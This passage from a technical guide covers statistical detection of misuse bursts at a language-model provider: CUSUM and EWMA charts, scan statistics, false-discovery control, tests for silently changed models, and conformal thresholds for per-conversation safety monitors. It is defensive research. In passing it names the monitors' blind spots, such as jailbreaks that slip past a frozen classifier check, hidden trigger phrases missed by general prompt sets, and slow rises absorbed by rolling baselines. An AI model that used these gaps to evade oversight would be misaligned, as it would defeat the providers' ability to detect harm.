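| 2 | 11,150 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 10,803 |
| 3 | 10,640 | −0.24 | 0 | 10,770 |
| 4 | 11,380 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 10,892 |
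| 5 | 11,930 | 2.12 | 2.23 | 11,100 |
| 6 | 11,100 | 0.60 | 2.33 | 11,100 |
| 7 | 11,620 | 1.55 | 3.38 | 11,204 |
| 8 | 11,260 | 0.89 | 3.77 | 11,215 |
| 9 | 11,950 | 2.15 | 5.42 | 11,362 |

On day 5, the sum is 0.61 + 2.12 − 0.5 = 2.23. It passes 5 on day 9, the sixth day of the rise, and the EWMA passes its limit of 11,307 the same day. No single count comes near the fixed limit of 12,415.

The CUSUM also helps to date the event. The sum was last zero on day 3, so the best estimate is that the rise began on day 4. The new level is approximately:

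baseline + standard deviation × (k + sum ÷ days since the last zero)

This gives 10,770 + 548 × (0.5 + 5.42 ÷ 6), or about 11,540. The estimate tends to be too high, because an alarm is more likely just after a few unusually high counts.

The rule for k comes from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are at the raised level and at the baseline. For normally distributed counts, each day's z − k is proportional to the logarithm of this ratio. Bourazas cites a proof by George Moustakides that no other chart with the same average run length detects the chosen shift faster. The proof applies only if the baseline is right and the real shift matches the chosen one.

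To detect a rise in a small Poisson count from an average of μ₀ to μ₁, the provider adds up the raw counts and uses a different allowance, k = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ ln(μ₁/μ₀). The textbook chapter compares such a CUSUM with a fixed limit for a count that averages 4. The CUSUM raises a false alarm every 422 observations on average, against 352 for the fixed limit, and detects a rise to 6 in 9.7 observations instead of 23.5. The fixed limit detects a rise to 10 slightly faster, in 2.4 observations instead of 2.6. People therefore often run the two charts together, as both the chapter and Bourazas note.

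### Trading false alarms against delay

SAS, another maker of statistics software, publishes average run lengths for many CUSUM settings. The table below lists some of them for charts that detect only rises. The last row follows from the normal distribution. The first column of results gives the mean gap between false alarms, and the others give the mean number of observations before an alarm when a shift of the stated size is present from the start.

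| Setting | No shift | 0.5 standard deviations | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| k = 0.5, h = 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| k = 0.5, h = 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| k = 0.5, h = 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| k = 0.25, h = 8 | 737 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| k = 1, h = 2.5 | 716 | 68.2 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
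| Fixed limit, L = 3 | 741 | 161 | 44 | 15 | 2.0 |

Raising h from 5 to 6 makes false alarms almost three times as rare and delays the detection of a 1.5-standard-deviation shift by just one day. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund explains this good bargain:

average run length ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) ÷ (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

With no shift, the exponential term dominates, so the gap between false alarms grows exponentially with h. After a shift, the same formula applies, with k replaced by k minus the shift. For any sizeable shift, the exponential term is then close to zero, and the delay grows only in proportion to h. For the example's shift of 1.4, the formula gives a delay of 6.2 days.

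A provider that also wants to detect a failed filter needs a second CUSUM for drops in the count. The false alarm rates of the two charts add, so with k = 0.5 and h = 5 the average run length falls from 931 to 465. The provider could restore the original run length by raising h slightly.

After fixing a problem, the provider can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero, so that the chart reacts sooner if the fix failed. According to the textbook chapter, this head start cuts the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while reducing the average run length only from 465 to 430.

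An alarm doesn't prove that the average has risen. In one of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation without changing the average cuts a CUSUM's average run length from 200 to about 15. More clustered flags would have the same effect for a provider.

### The Farrington method

Public health agencies have long had to find outbreaks in counts with trends and seasons. Salmon and colleagues described the Farrington method in 2014 as the method of choice at European public health institutes. It fits a curve to comparable past periods and tests whether the newest count lies too far above it:

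log(expected count) = α + β × time

variance = φ × expected count

limit = expected count × (1 + ⅔ × z × s ÷ expected count)^1.5

The term β allows for a steady trend, and s is the standard deviation of the new count around its prediction, including the uncertainty of the fitted curve. The power of 1.5 corrects for the skew of small counts. For example, the homework company normally produces 3 phishing flags a day, and a z of 2.58 should produce a false alarm on 0.5% of days. If the fitted curve has no uncertainty and the counts are Poisson, a plain limit of 3 + 2.58 × √3 raises an alarm at 8 or more flags, which happens on 1.2% of ordinary days, while the Farrington limit raises one at 9 or more, which happens on 0.4%.

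The original method uses counts from the same season of earlier years. With b years and a window of w weeks on each side, it has b × (2w + 1) past counts, or 35 for five years and three weeks. Few language model services have five comparable years, but they can use the weekly cycle in place of the annual one. To judge the count for Tuesday at 14:00, a provider could use the hourly counts for 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00 on the previous eight Tuesdays, 24 in all. The improved version uses the whole history and fits a factor for each part of the season. Both versions then refit the curve with less weight on past periods that had unusually high counts, which limits the effect of past events that nobody excluded.

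Its main weakness, shared with fixed limits, is that it tests only the newest count, so it would probably miss the lasting rise to 11,540. It can also produce more or fewer false alarms than its setting implies. In simulations of sick leave at 50 companies, *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* found that an implementation of the method missed the intended false positive rate of 2.5% by more than a new mixed-effects model did. The new model's rate was slightly below 2.5%.

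*Lean back and wait for the alarm?* compared six detectors on hospital infections. The Farrington method caught all seven sporadic outbreaks, and a negative binomial CUSUM caught five. However, the test required an alarm in the first interval of the outbreak, which disadvantages a method like CUSUM that accumulates evidence. On endemic outbreaks, the Farrington method accounted for six of the nine cases of excessive false alarms.

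### Bayesian change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, estimate how long ago the level last changed, rather than testing against a fixed baseline. They call this time the "run length", which is unrelated to a detector's average run length.

The method keeps a probability for every possible time of the last change. When a new count arrives, it repeats four steps:

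1. For each possible time, calculate how probable the new count is, given only the counts since then.
2. Multiply that by the existing probability and by 1 − H, where H is the chance of a change at any step.
3. Add up the corresponding products with H instead of 1 − H, which gives the weight for a new change.
4. Divide all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The provider has to choose H and a prior, which describes the levels the provider considers plausible after a change. Adams and MacKay used H = 1/250 for daily stock returns and 1/1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mine disasters. For counts, they used a Poisson model with a gamma prior, which makes the probabilities easy to update.

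Suppose the homework company averages 3 flags a day for 30 days, then has 9 flags on each of the next three days. A simplified calculation compares two explanations, that the old level continues or that a new one began on the first of the three days, using H = 1/250 and a broad prior with an average of 10. The first count of 9 is about 14 times as probable if the level changed, but changes are rare, so the probability of a change is only 5% after one day. It rises to 58% after the second day and 97% after the third.

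Such a probability is easier to interpret than a CUSUM value, and the provider doesn't have to choose a shift size in advance. But the result depends on the prior. If the provider had used the narrower prior from the coal-mine example, which has an average of 1, the first count of 9 would have been evidence against a change. The method also assumes that counts between two changes are independent and have a constant level, so an unmodelled weekend effect looks like a change, and so does overdispersion if the provider uses a plain Poisson model. The method doesn't guarantee a particular average run length, so the provider has to choose an alarm threshold, such as 95%, and measure on past data how often the probability exceeds it in ordinary traffic.

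The computation grows with the history, because the change could have happened on any past day. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely days once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as one in 10,000, which keeps the average computation roughly constant.

### Gaps between very rare violations

Daily counts contain little information about the rarest harms. If reviewers confirm a conversation in which the model gave real help towards a biological weapon once every 20 days on average, nearly every daily count is 0 or 1. The provider can instead measure the time between consecutive violations. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, the chance that a gap is shorter than t is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average gap.

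A single short gap between violations is weak evidence of a rise. To keep the chance of a false alarm at about 0.135% per gap, the same as for a three-standard-deviation limit, the provider could raise an alarm only when a gap was shorter than 39 minutes. It works better to add several gaps together. The chance that three consecutive gaps total less than 4.2 days is also about 0.135%, so the provider would raise an alarm when four violations occurred within that time.

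A CUSUM can also track the gaps between violations. To detect a doubling of the rate, each new gap adds ln 2 − gap/m to the sum, where m is the normal mean gap and the sum can't fall below zero. If m is 20 days, a gap of 5 days adds 0.44 and one of 20 days subtracts 0.31. The chart updates only when a violation occurs, so a logging failure looks like a long safe period. One persistent user can also produce several short gaps. The provider can avoid this by counting only the first violation from each account. Measuring gaps in conversations instead of days adjusts for changes in traffic.

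### What breaks the guarantees

The published run lengths assume independent observations. In real traffic, daily counts are often autocorrelated, meaning that today's count resembles yesterday's, because a prompt that spreads on Monday is still popular on Tuesday. Bourazas reports that a CUSUM with a nominal average run length of 200 has an actual run length of 38 if each day's deviation from the baseline carries over half of the previous day's. False alarms are then about five times as frequent.

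The standard remedy is to predict each count from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. This slows detection because, with the same carry-over, the predictions absorb half of a lasting rise after the first day. The shift of 1.4 standard deviations in the example then becomes a shift of 0.8 standard deviations in the errors. Dependence between successive values also affects more elaborate tests. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), which monitors a compressed model as it writes an answer, acknowledges that its formal guarantee may not hold on real text for this reason.

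Even if the counts are independent, the provider can only estimate the baseline. If the estimated standard deviation is too low, the limits are too narrow. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 100 past observations. L, which sets the width of the limits, has to increase from 2.938 to about 3.38 to give 90% confidence that the EWMA's average run length is at least 465.

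Holidays can cause a false burst, even after the provider divides the number of flags by volume. Assume that 600,000 of the million conversations come from business customers, with a flag rate of 0.5%, and 400,000 come from consumers, with a rate of 1.94%, for the usual total of 10,770 flags. On a public holiday, business traffic falls to 150,000 conversations while consumer traffic stays the same. The number of flags falls to about 8,500, but the overall flag rate rises by 44% because most of the remaining traffic comes from consumers. The provider can avoid this by calculating the expected count for each type of customer separately and adding the results. A holiday factor in the model also helps, but each holiday provides only one day of history a year.

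Product launches are harder because no earlier period is comparable. A provider could start a new baseline on launch day, but if the new model refuses less often, the extra violations become part of that baseline. Keeping some traffic on the old version for a week or two and comparing the two versions' flag rates on the same days is safer. The customers kept on the old version should be chosen at random, since those who switch early may use the model differently.

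A rolling baseline can also hide a slow rise. If flags grow by 1% a day and the baseline is the mean of the previous seven days, each count is about 4% above the baseline, or 0.8 standard deviations. A fixed limit at three standard deviations would take more than ten weeks on average to raise an alarm, and flags would have doubled by then. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 would take about two and a half weeks. A model with a trend term may never raise an alarm, because it treats the growth as the trend. The provider can guard against this by also comparing each week with a fixed period whose violations it has checked by hand.

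### Tests on AI systems and service telemetry

Published tests of these methods on deployed systems mostly concern accuracy or network traffic rather than misuse. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative test, which applied CUSUMs to a model that looks for cancer in mammograms. The test used real images but simulated the change by applying a filter that removes noise. The filter raised the model's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, from 83.7% to 87.6%, or about 1.6 standard deviations.

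With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the CUSUM detected the change in 3.1 days on average and raised a false alarm every 285 days. Raising h to 5 increased the average detection time to 4.1 days but reduced false alarms to one every 990 days. The published tables predict this favourable trade-off for a shift close to the 1.4 in the running example. The false alarm figures are extrapolated from many short runs, because each simulated history had only 60 days before the change.

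A second experiment by Prathapan and colleagues shows that false alarms are harder to predict than delays. They monitored a different accuracy measure for a simple classifier, with h = 5 and k = 0.6. The delay was 39 days, close to the theoretical 37. But false alarms came every 474 days, compared with every 1,251 days in simulated, normally distributed data with the same mean and standard deviation. Delay depends mostly on the average, while false alarms depend on rare extreme values, which often occur more frequently than a normal distribution predicts.

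More complex models don't necessarily do better. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* trains a neural network to estimate the likelihood ratio and sets its threshold by resampling blocks of past data, which preserves some of the autocorrelation. In tests on hourly network data and simulated changes, it needed 1.2 to 1.3 observations to detect a change, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for an ordinary CUSUM and 28 to 55 for a CUSUM on the prediction errors of another neural network. The first two methods' delays are so close to one observation that most of the changes were probably large, so the tests provide little evidence about small lasting rises.

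Two recent studies apply CUSUMs to services that run language models. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) describes a system that distributes requests among companies hosting open-weight models. The system uses a CUSUM on answers labelled right or wrong to detect when an approved company's accuracy declines. It raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 100. In theory, this guarantees only that false alarms are at least 100 labelled answers apart on average. The actual gap is usually longer, but a provider with thousands of labels a day would want a much higher threshold.

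*Conditional Calibration Contracts under Coupled Load* (2026) shows how much raising the threshold to avoid false alarms can reduce detection. It replayed recordings of a system after its model had been swapped for a different version. With a low threshold, the CUSUM detected 30 of 40 swaps, with a median delay of 6.2 seconds, and raised five false alarms. With a higher threshold, it raised no false alarms but detected only 13 swaps. The study chose the thresholds on the same recordings it used to count false alarms, so a live system could do worse.

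Thresholds also don't transfer well. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a CUSUM to detect when a small model's reasoning goes wrong. Keeping alarms to about 5% of healthy answers required a threshold of 11.4 on one set of maths problems and 47.7 on a harder set. The first threshold was based on only 3 alarms in 62 healthy answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Before using a threshold copied from a table, such as h = 5, a provider should run the detector on months of its own ordinary traffic and count the alarms.

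## Finding where the rise comes from

A burst in one account can disappear in the platform's total, as it did when the homework company's phishing flags rose from 3 to 60 a day. The percentage rise in the total equals the slice's percentage rise times its share of all flags before the burst. Here that is 1,900% times 0.15%, or just under 3%. In the company's own count, the 57 extra flags are a rise of about 33 standard deviations, assuming a Poisson distribution.

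Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem when simulating a mild drop in the quality of a model's answers on one topic. A single test across all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong model scored 30% of the answers. Separate tests for each topic detected it with the same amount of scoring.

### Counting by slice

The provider therefore counts flags and conversations for each slice and gives each slice its own baseline. The slices overlap, because one conversation counts toward an account, a country, a topic and a model version. Combinations such as one topic in one country narrow the search further but leave fewer flags in each slice.

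Small slices have too little history for a reliable baseline. An account with 3 flags in 50 conversations has a flag rate of 6%, but one flag fewer would have made it 4%. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each slice's rate towards the average, more strongly the less data the slice has:

estimated rate = (m × average rate + flags) ÷ (m + conversations)

The setting m is the number of conversations at which the slice's own history counts as much as the average. With m = 1,000 and an average rate of 1.077%, the estimate for the small account is 1.3%. An account with 1,200 flags in 20,000 conversations also has a raw rate of 6%, but its estimate is 5.8%. The provider can set m by dividing the average rate by the variance of the true rates across accounts. If those rates have a standard deviation of about 0.33 percentage points, m is about 1,000.

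The average should come from similar accounts, since a new security firm will probably resemble other security firms more than a homework service. The provider should shrink only the baseline, because shrinking today's count as well would hide bursts in small accounts.

### Scanning groups and time windows

Testing each slice separately can miss a small rise spread across many accounts. A scan statistic searches over groups of slices and time windows for the combination that departs most from its baseline. *Semantic Scan* (2016) describes the epidemiologist Martin Kulldorff's version, which searches circles of varying size on a map for clusters of disease. A provider can group accounts by country, industry, reseller or week of registration instead, since it has no such map.

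For each group and window, the scan compares two explanations. Either the flags still arrive at the baseline rate, or they arrive at the rate that fits the observed count best. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is:

C × ln(C ÷ B) − (C − B)

C is the observed count and B is the baseline. The scan sets the ratio's logarithm to zero if C is below B, because it is meant to detect only rises. Suppose 20 education companies, including the homework company from the earlier example, normally produce a total of 60 phishing flags a day.

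| Group | Window | Baseline | Flags | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework company | 1 day | 3 | 9 | 3.9 |
| Homework company | 3 days | 9 | 21 | 5.8 |
| All education companies | 1 day | 60 | 80 | 3.0 |
| All education companies | 3 days | 180 | 240 | 9.0 |
| Whole platform | 3 days | 6,000 | 6,075 | 0.5 |

The value is highest for all the education companies combined over three days. An analyst who looked only at the homework company would have found a rise, but might have suspended that customer even though the method was already spreading among students elsewhere.

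In a single test on ordinary traffic, the chance of a count of 240 or more against a baseline of 180 is about 1 in 85,000. But a scan tries many combinations. If it covers 10,000, up to 12% of scans on ordinary traffic will contain something equally unlikely. The provider can correct for this by simulating ordinary traffic, say 999 times, scanning each simulated data set the same way and keeping only its largest ratio. *Anomaly Detection in Spatio-Temporal Data* (2023) gives the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme on ordinary traffic) as R ÷ (M + 1), where M is the number of simulations and R is the rank of the real result. If the real ratio is third highest among the 1,000, the p-value is 0.003.

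The simulated counts must be as overdispersed as real ones, or ordinary clusters of flags will look significant. If the provider doesn't know the ordinary rate, *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) recommends shuffling the observed values many times or replacing them with their ranks, which makes the test more robust to outliers. Shuffling raw hourly counts would destroy the daily cycle, so a provider should shuffle deviations from the baseline instead.

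A scan contains many more small windows than large ones, so the largest chance results tend to come from small windows. Using a single limit for all sizes makes slight rises across large windows unnecessarily hard to detect. Walther (2010), in *Optimal and fast detection of spatial clusters with scan statistics*, solves this by grouping windows by size and giving each group its own limit.

Scans can also use p-values instead of counts, which puts very different slices on a common scale. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) searches for groups in which too many p-values are low. For example, if 12 of 200 accounts from the same reseller have p-values below 0.01, when about two would be expected by chance, the reseller is worth investigating. The analyst can then repeat the search for a second group, but the standard test is conservative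 for later groups and may miss a real one.

### The cost of many tests

Suppose the provider tests 2,000 slices every hour, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per test. It then runs 48,000 tests a day and raises 48 false alarms on average, even if no slice has a real rise.

The Bonferroni correction divides the total risk the provider will accept by the number of tests. To average one false alarm a day across 48,000 daily tests, each test can have a false alarm rate of 1 ÷ 48,000, or 0.0021%. If a slice averages 4 flags an hour and its counts follow a Poisson distribution, this raises the limit from 12 flags to 15. For one false alarm every ten days, the limit is 17. A jump to 40 flags still triggers an alarm immediately, but a rise to 13 no longer does.

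The Bonferroni correction works under any dependence between the tests, because the average number of false alarms is the sum of the individual rates. Dependence only makes the false alarms bunch together. For example, a chance rise in a large account may also trigger alarms for its country and its main topic.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false (counted as zero when there are no alarms). The provider sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and gives the one at rank k a limit of k × q ÷ m, where q is the acceptable share and m is the number of tests. It then raises an alarm for the slice with the last p-value within its limit and for every slice ranked before it. The table shows the lowest six of 2,000 made-up p-values, with q = 10%.

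| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | 0.00010 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | 0.00021 | 0.00005 | 0.00020 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |
| 6 | 0.00090 | 0.00005 | 0.00030 |

Bonferroni raises two alarms and Benjamini-Hochberg raises five. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the fourth slice gets an alarm even though its p-value exceeds its own limit, because the fifth slice's p-value is within its limit.

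The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or, roughly, if they tend to rise together, as those for an account and its country do. It may fail if a rise in one slice pushes others down, for example when the provider measures each slice as a share of all flags. A later version by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli allows any dependence between tests, but with 2,000 tests its limits are about eight times as strict.

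A 10% false discovery rate also gives a weaker guarantee than it appears to when the provider applies the procedure every hour. In hours with no event, every alarm is false, and the procedure can raise at least one alarm in up to 10% of those hours, or 2.4 hours a day. At that rate, if real events occur once a week, most of the week's alarms will be false, even though the procedure keeps the false discovery rate within 10% for each hour.

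### Tests that arrive over time

Online rules control the false discovery rate over the whole sequence of tests, giving each new test a limit that depends only on earlier results. One of them, LOND, divides q among all future tests in advance, then multiplies each test's share by one plus the number of alarms so far. The shares must shrink because they add up to q over an endless sequence. If they shrink in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of the test, the limit after one day of 48,000 tests without an alarm is about 3 in 100 billion. Shares that shrink more slowly help, but long quiet periods still make the test less sensitive.

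The original proofs for LOND assume independent tests, but tests on consecutive hours of one account are rarely independent. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) introduced rules that address both extreme rarity and dependence over time. *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) compared several rules on counts of New York taxi passengers. Inside periods that people had labelled as abnormal, its own rule raised 201 alarms, LORD++ raised 178 and LOND raised 137. Alarms in the same period point to a single event, so the rules may differ less in how many events they find.

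The overall chance of a false alarm also rises when the provider repeatedly tests the same growing set of data. Li ran a conventional test with a 5% false alarm rate each time a new score arrived, and it eventually raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences where nothing had changed.

An e-process limits the chance of a false alarm however often the provider checks. It works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the baseline before each new count. If the baseline is right, the bets are at best fair and the capital doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches an alarm limit of 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 2,000 slices to 5%, a Bonferroni correction sets the limit for each slice at 2,000 ÷ 0.05, or 40,000. Successive counts may depend on each other as long as the baseline takes the earlier ones into account. The guarantee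 covers the whole life of the detector, which is stricter than most providers need. A provider that accepts a false alarm every few months can use a lower limit and detect events sooner.

### Telling apart users, model and classifier

Once the provider knows which slices have risen, it has to find out whether the users, the model or the classifier changed. It can do this with three checks, two of which need preparation before the burst.

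To check the classifier, the provider stores a set of old conversations and has the live classifier score them again. Any change in the scores must come from the classifier, because the text is the same. The set has to be large to measure a small change precisely. In the running example, an update that raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1% adds about 1,000 flags a day. The same update adds only about 10 flags on a set of 10,000 stored conversations, which is compatible with anywhere from about 500 to 1,800 extra flags a day. With 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to about 800 to 1,200.

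To check the model, the provider sends a fixed set of prompts through the live system, including its system prompt and filters. It scores the answers with a stored copy of the old classifier, so that a classifier update isn't mistaken for a change in the model. Detecting a change takes far fewer borderline prompts than ordinary ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of violations from 0.1% to 0.2%, the provider would need about 23,500 ordinary prompts before the change and as many after it. If the model gives a forbidden answer to 20% of the borderline prompts and this rises to 40%, about 80 before and 80 after are enough. tianpan.co's *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, a practitioner's blog post, suggests running between 50 and a few hundred such prompts every day, including some that the model should clearly refuse. A rise in forbidden answers to these prompts shows that refusals have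 weakened, but not how many more violations occur in ordinary traffic.

The third check recalculates the flag rate with the mix of customers held constant. Together, the checks point to the most likely cause.

| Fixed prompts, old classifier | Frozen conversations, live classifier | Flag rate at constant mix | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | No change | Different mix of customers |
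| No change | No change | Rise | Users' behaviour |
| More violations | No change | Rise | Model or system prompt |
| No change | More flags | Rise | Classifier |

Li automated the check on the scoring model. A strong language model scored a product's answers and, at regular intervals, rescored a fixed set that people had labelled. If an alarm on the fixed set came before the main alarm, or within a set number of answers after it, the system attributed the main alarm to the scoring model. It did so correctly in all 60 runs in which Li replaced the scoring model with another version, and in 110 of 120 runs in which stricter instructions had distorted the main scores. The fixed set needs frequent rescoring. Otherwise, its alarm comes too late and the system attributes the main alarm to the product. These tests measured answer quality rather than violations, which are much rarer, so a safety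 classifier would probably need more rescoring.

Li's rule also attributes a rise to the scoring model when the product has changed at the same time. This is a serious weakness for a provider that launches a new model and new classifiers together, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Such a provider has to estimate how much each change contributed. If the new classifier adds 1,000 flags a day on old conversations and the total has risen by 3,000, the classifier update explains only about a third of the rise.

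*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged classifier can become less accurate because the conversations change. This won't show up in a frozen set, because if a new jailbreak gets past the classifier, the classifier's scores on old conversations stay the same. People therefore have to label fresh conversations too. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 new items a week, with extra weight on the newest material. At least three people label each item, so the team can check whether the model disagrees with the majority more than individual reviewers do. A sample of 300 conversations would be far too small for rare violations.

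### Holding the traffic mix constant

Assume again that business customers have a flag rate of 0.5% and consumers have one of 1.94%. Consumers then grow from 40% to 50% of conversations, and their flag rate rises to 2.10%. The overall rate rises by 0.224 percentage points, from 1.076% to 1.30%. With the new mix and the old rates, it would have been 1.22%, so the change in mix accounts for 0.144 points of the rise and the higher consumer rate for the other 0.08.

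Statisticians call this a Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The result depends on the order of the steps. If the provider changes the consumer rate first and the mix second, the mix explains 0.16 points instead of 0.144. That difference is harmless, but *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the consumer rate stays at 1.94% while a jailbreak raises the business rate to 2.5%. At the old rates, the shift towards consumers adds 0.144 points, but at the new rates it subtracts 0.056. The provider should calculate the mix effect at both sets of rates and be suspicious if the conclusions differ.

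Many characteristics produce too many groups for a table. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which concerns credit-risk models, trains a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the mix has hardly changed. Otherwise, its output provides weights that make the old records resemble the new ones. A provider could use such weights on last month's conversations and recalculate their flag rate.

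Country, language and customer type are safer characteristics to use than the text of the prompts. If the provider includes the text, conversations that use a new jailbreak count as a change in the mix, and the method will attribute the resulting rise to the mix instead of the jailbreak. Even with the safer characteristics, the provider should examine new customers separately, because last month's data may contain no similar customers.

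### Experiments on detecting a changed model

A provider usually knows when it releases a model, but it may not notice an accidental change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Most research on detecting such changes assumes the tester is a customer who can reach the model only through an API, the interface programs use to send prompts and receive answers. A provider can run the same tests on its own service.

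*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared two sets of answers to the same 25 prompts to continue Wikipedia passages. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers from the same set match more often than answers from different sets, the models probably differ. The test judges significance by comparing this result with those for pairs of sets that both come from the original model. With an average of 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, it detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as added watermarks or quantization (storing the model's weights less precisely to save computation). In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models differed from the published versions, according to the test.

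The test is much weaker on small changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a simpler test on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. The simpler test sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer. It ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the older test. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with the simpler test and $146 with the older one. Over more than four months, hourly requests to 189 services revealed 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

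Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the model can make one of the two tokens disappear from the answers. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the test reached 90% on the same measure of accuracy and cost $2.20 a year. It detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services over 23 days, and a public list of updates confirmed one of the changes.

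All of these tests can react to changes unrelated to safety. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a model 800 short requests every hour. It detected four of five deliberate changes at the next check, including one that replaced only the software running the model. The fifth, a small reduction in the randomness of answers, took 18 checks to detect. When the system later raised an alarm about a commercial service, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

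In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) tested specifically for a change in harmful behaviour. They removed the safety training from three small open-weight models to varying degrees, gave the original and altered versions the same prompts, had a classifier score the answers for toxicity, and used an e-process to compare the scores. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama versions closest to the original, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

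Richter and colleagues also let the tester set a tolerance for changes too small to matter. They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, and toxicity rose in every case. The most toxic version, whose tasks included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, was worse than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. A provider should therefore run its safety prompts after every update, even those unrelated to safety. The test can still miss a change that affects only a few specific requests, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase, because a general set of prompts is unlikely to include them.

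## Following one conversation or account over time

The tests so far compare totals, such as a customer's flag count on Tuesday with its counts on earlier days. A provider can also follow a single sequence, such as the successive answers in one conversation or everything an account does in a month. This can reveal misuse too small to noticeably change any total, sometimes while the conversation is still going on. But checking the same sequence repeatedly gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

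### Repeated looks at one conversation

Suppose a monitor scores a conversation after every answer, and each score has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm. If the scores were independent, a harmless conversation with 20 answers would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of triggering at least one. For an agent scored after each of 200 steps, the chance would be 87%. Real scores are correlated because the monitor rereads mostly the same text each time, so the true figure for 20 answers is probably between 1% and 18%. The provider can't calculate it from the 1% rate alone.

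Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, therefore set the false alarm rate for the whole conversation. Their monitor receives a score after each step, which estimates the probability that the output is safe, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. A harmless conversation triggers a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ. To choose λ, the provider takes n conversations that people have labelled as harmless, records the lowest score in each, and picks the highest λ that satisfies this condition:

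n ÷ (n + 1) × share of the n conversations that trigger an alarm + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest false alarm rate the provider will accept. With 999 conversations and an ε of 1%, at most 9 of them may trigger an alarm. The term 1 ÷ (n + 1) counts the next conversation as a false alarm, which compensates for the limited sample. Because of this term, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled conversations and a limit of 0.01% at least 9,999, and at these minimum sizes none of the conversations may trigger an alarm.

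This procedure, called conformal risk control, keeps the false alarm rate at or below ε on average over all the samples the provider might have drawn, but the rate resulting from any one sample can be higher. In the example with 999 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7% (a 95% range), and it would exceed 1% almost half the time. With a million conversations a day, that range corresponds to about 5,000 to 17,000 daily false alarms.

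Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter procedure, which controls the rate with high probability. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate and picks the highest λ that keeps this bound within ε. At 95% confidence, the bound they used would allow only 3 of the 999 conversations to trigger an alarm, instead of 9. The true rate would then exceed 1% for at most one sample in 20. However, the lower threshold catches fewer violations.

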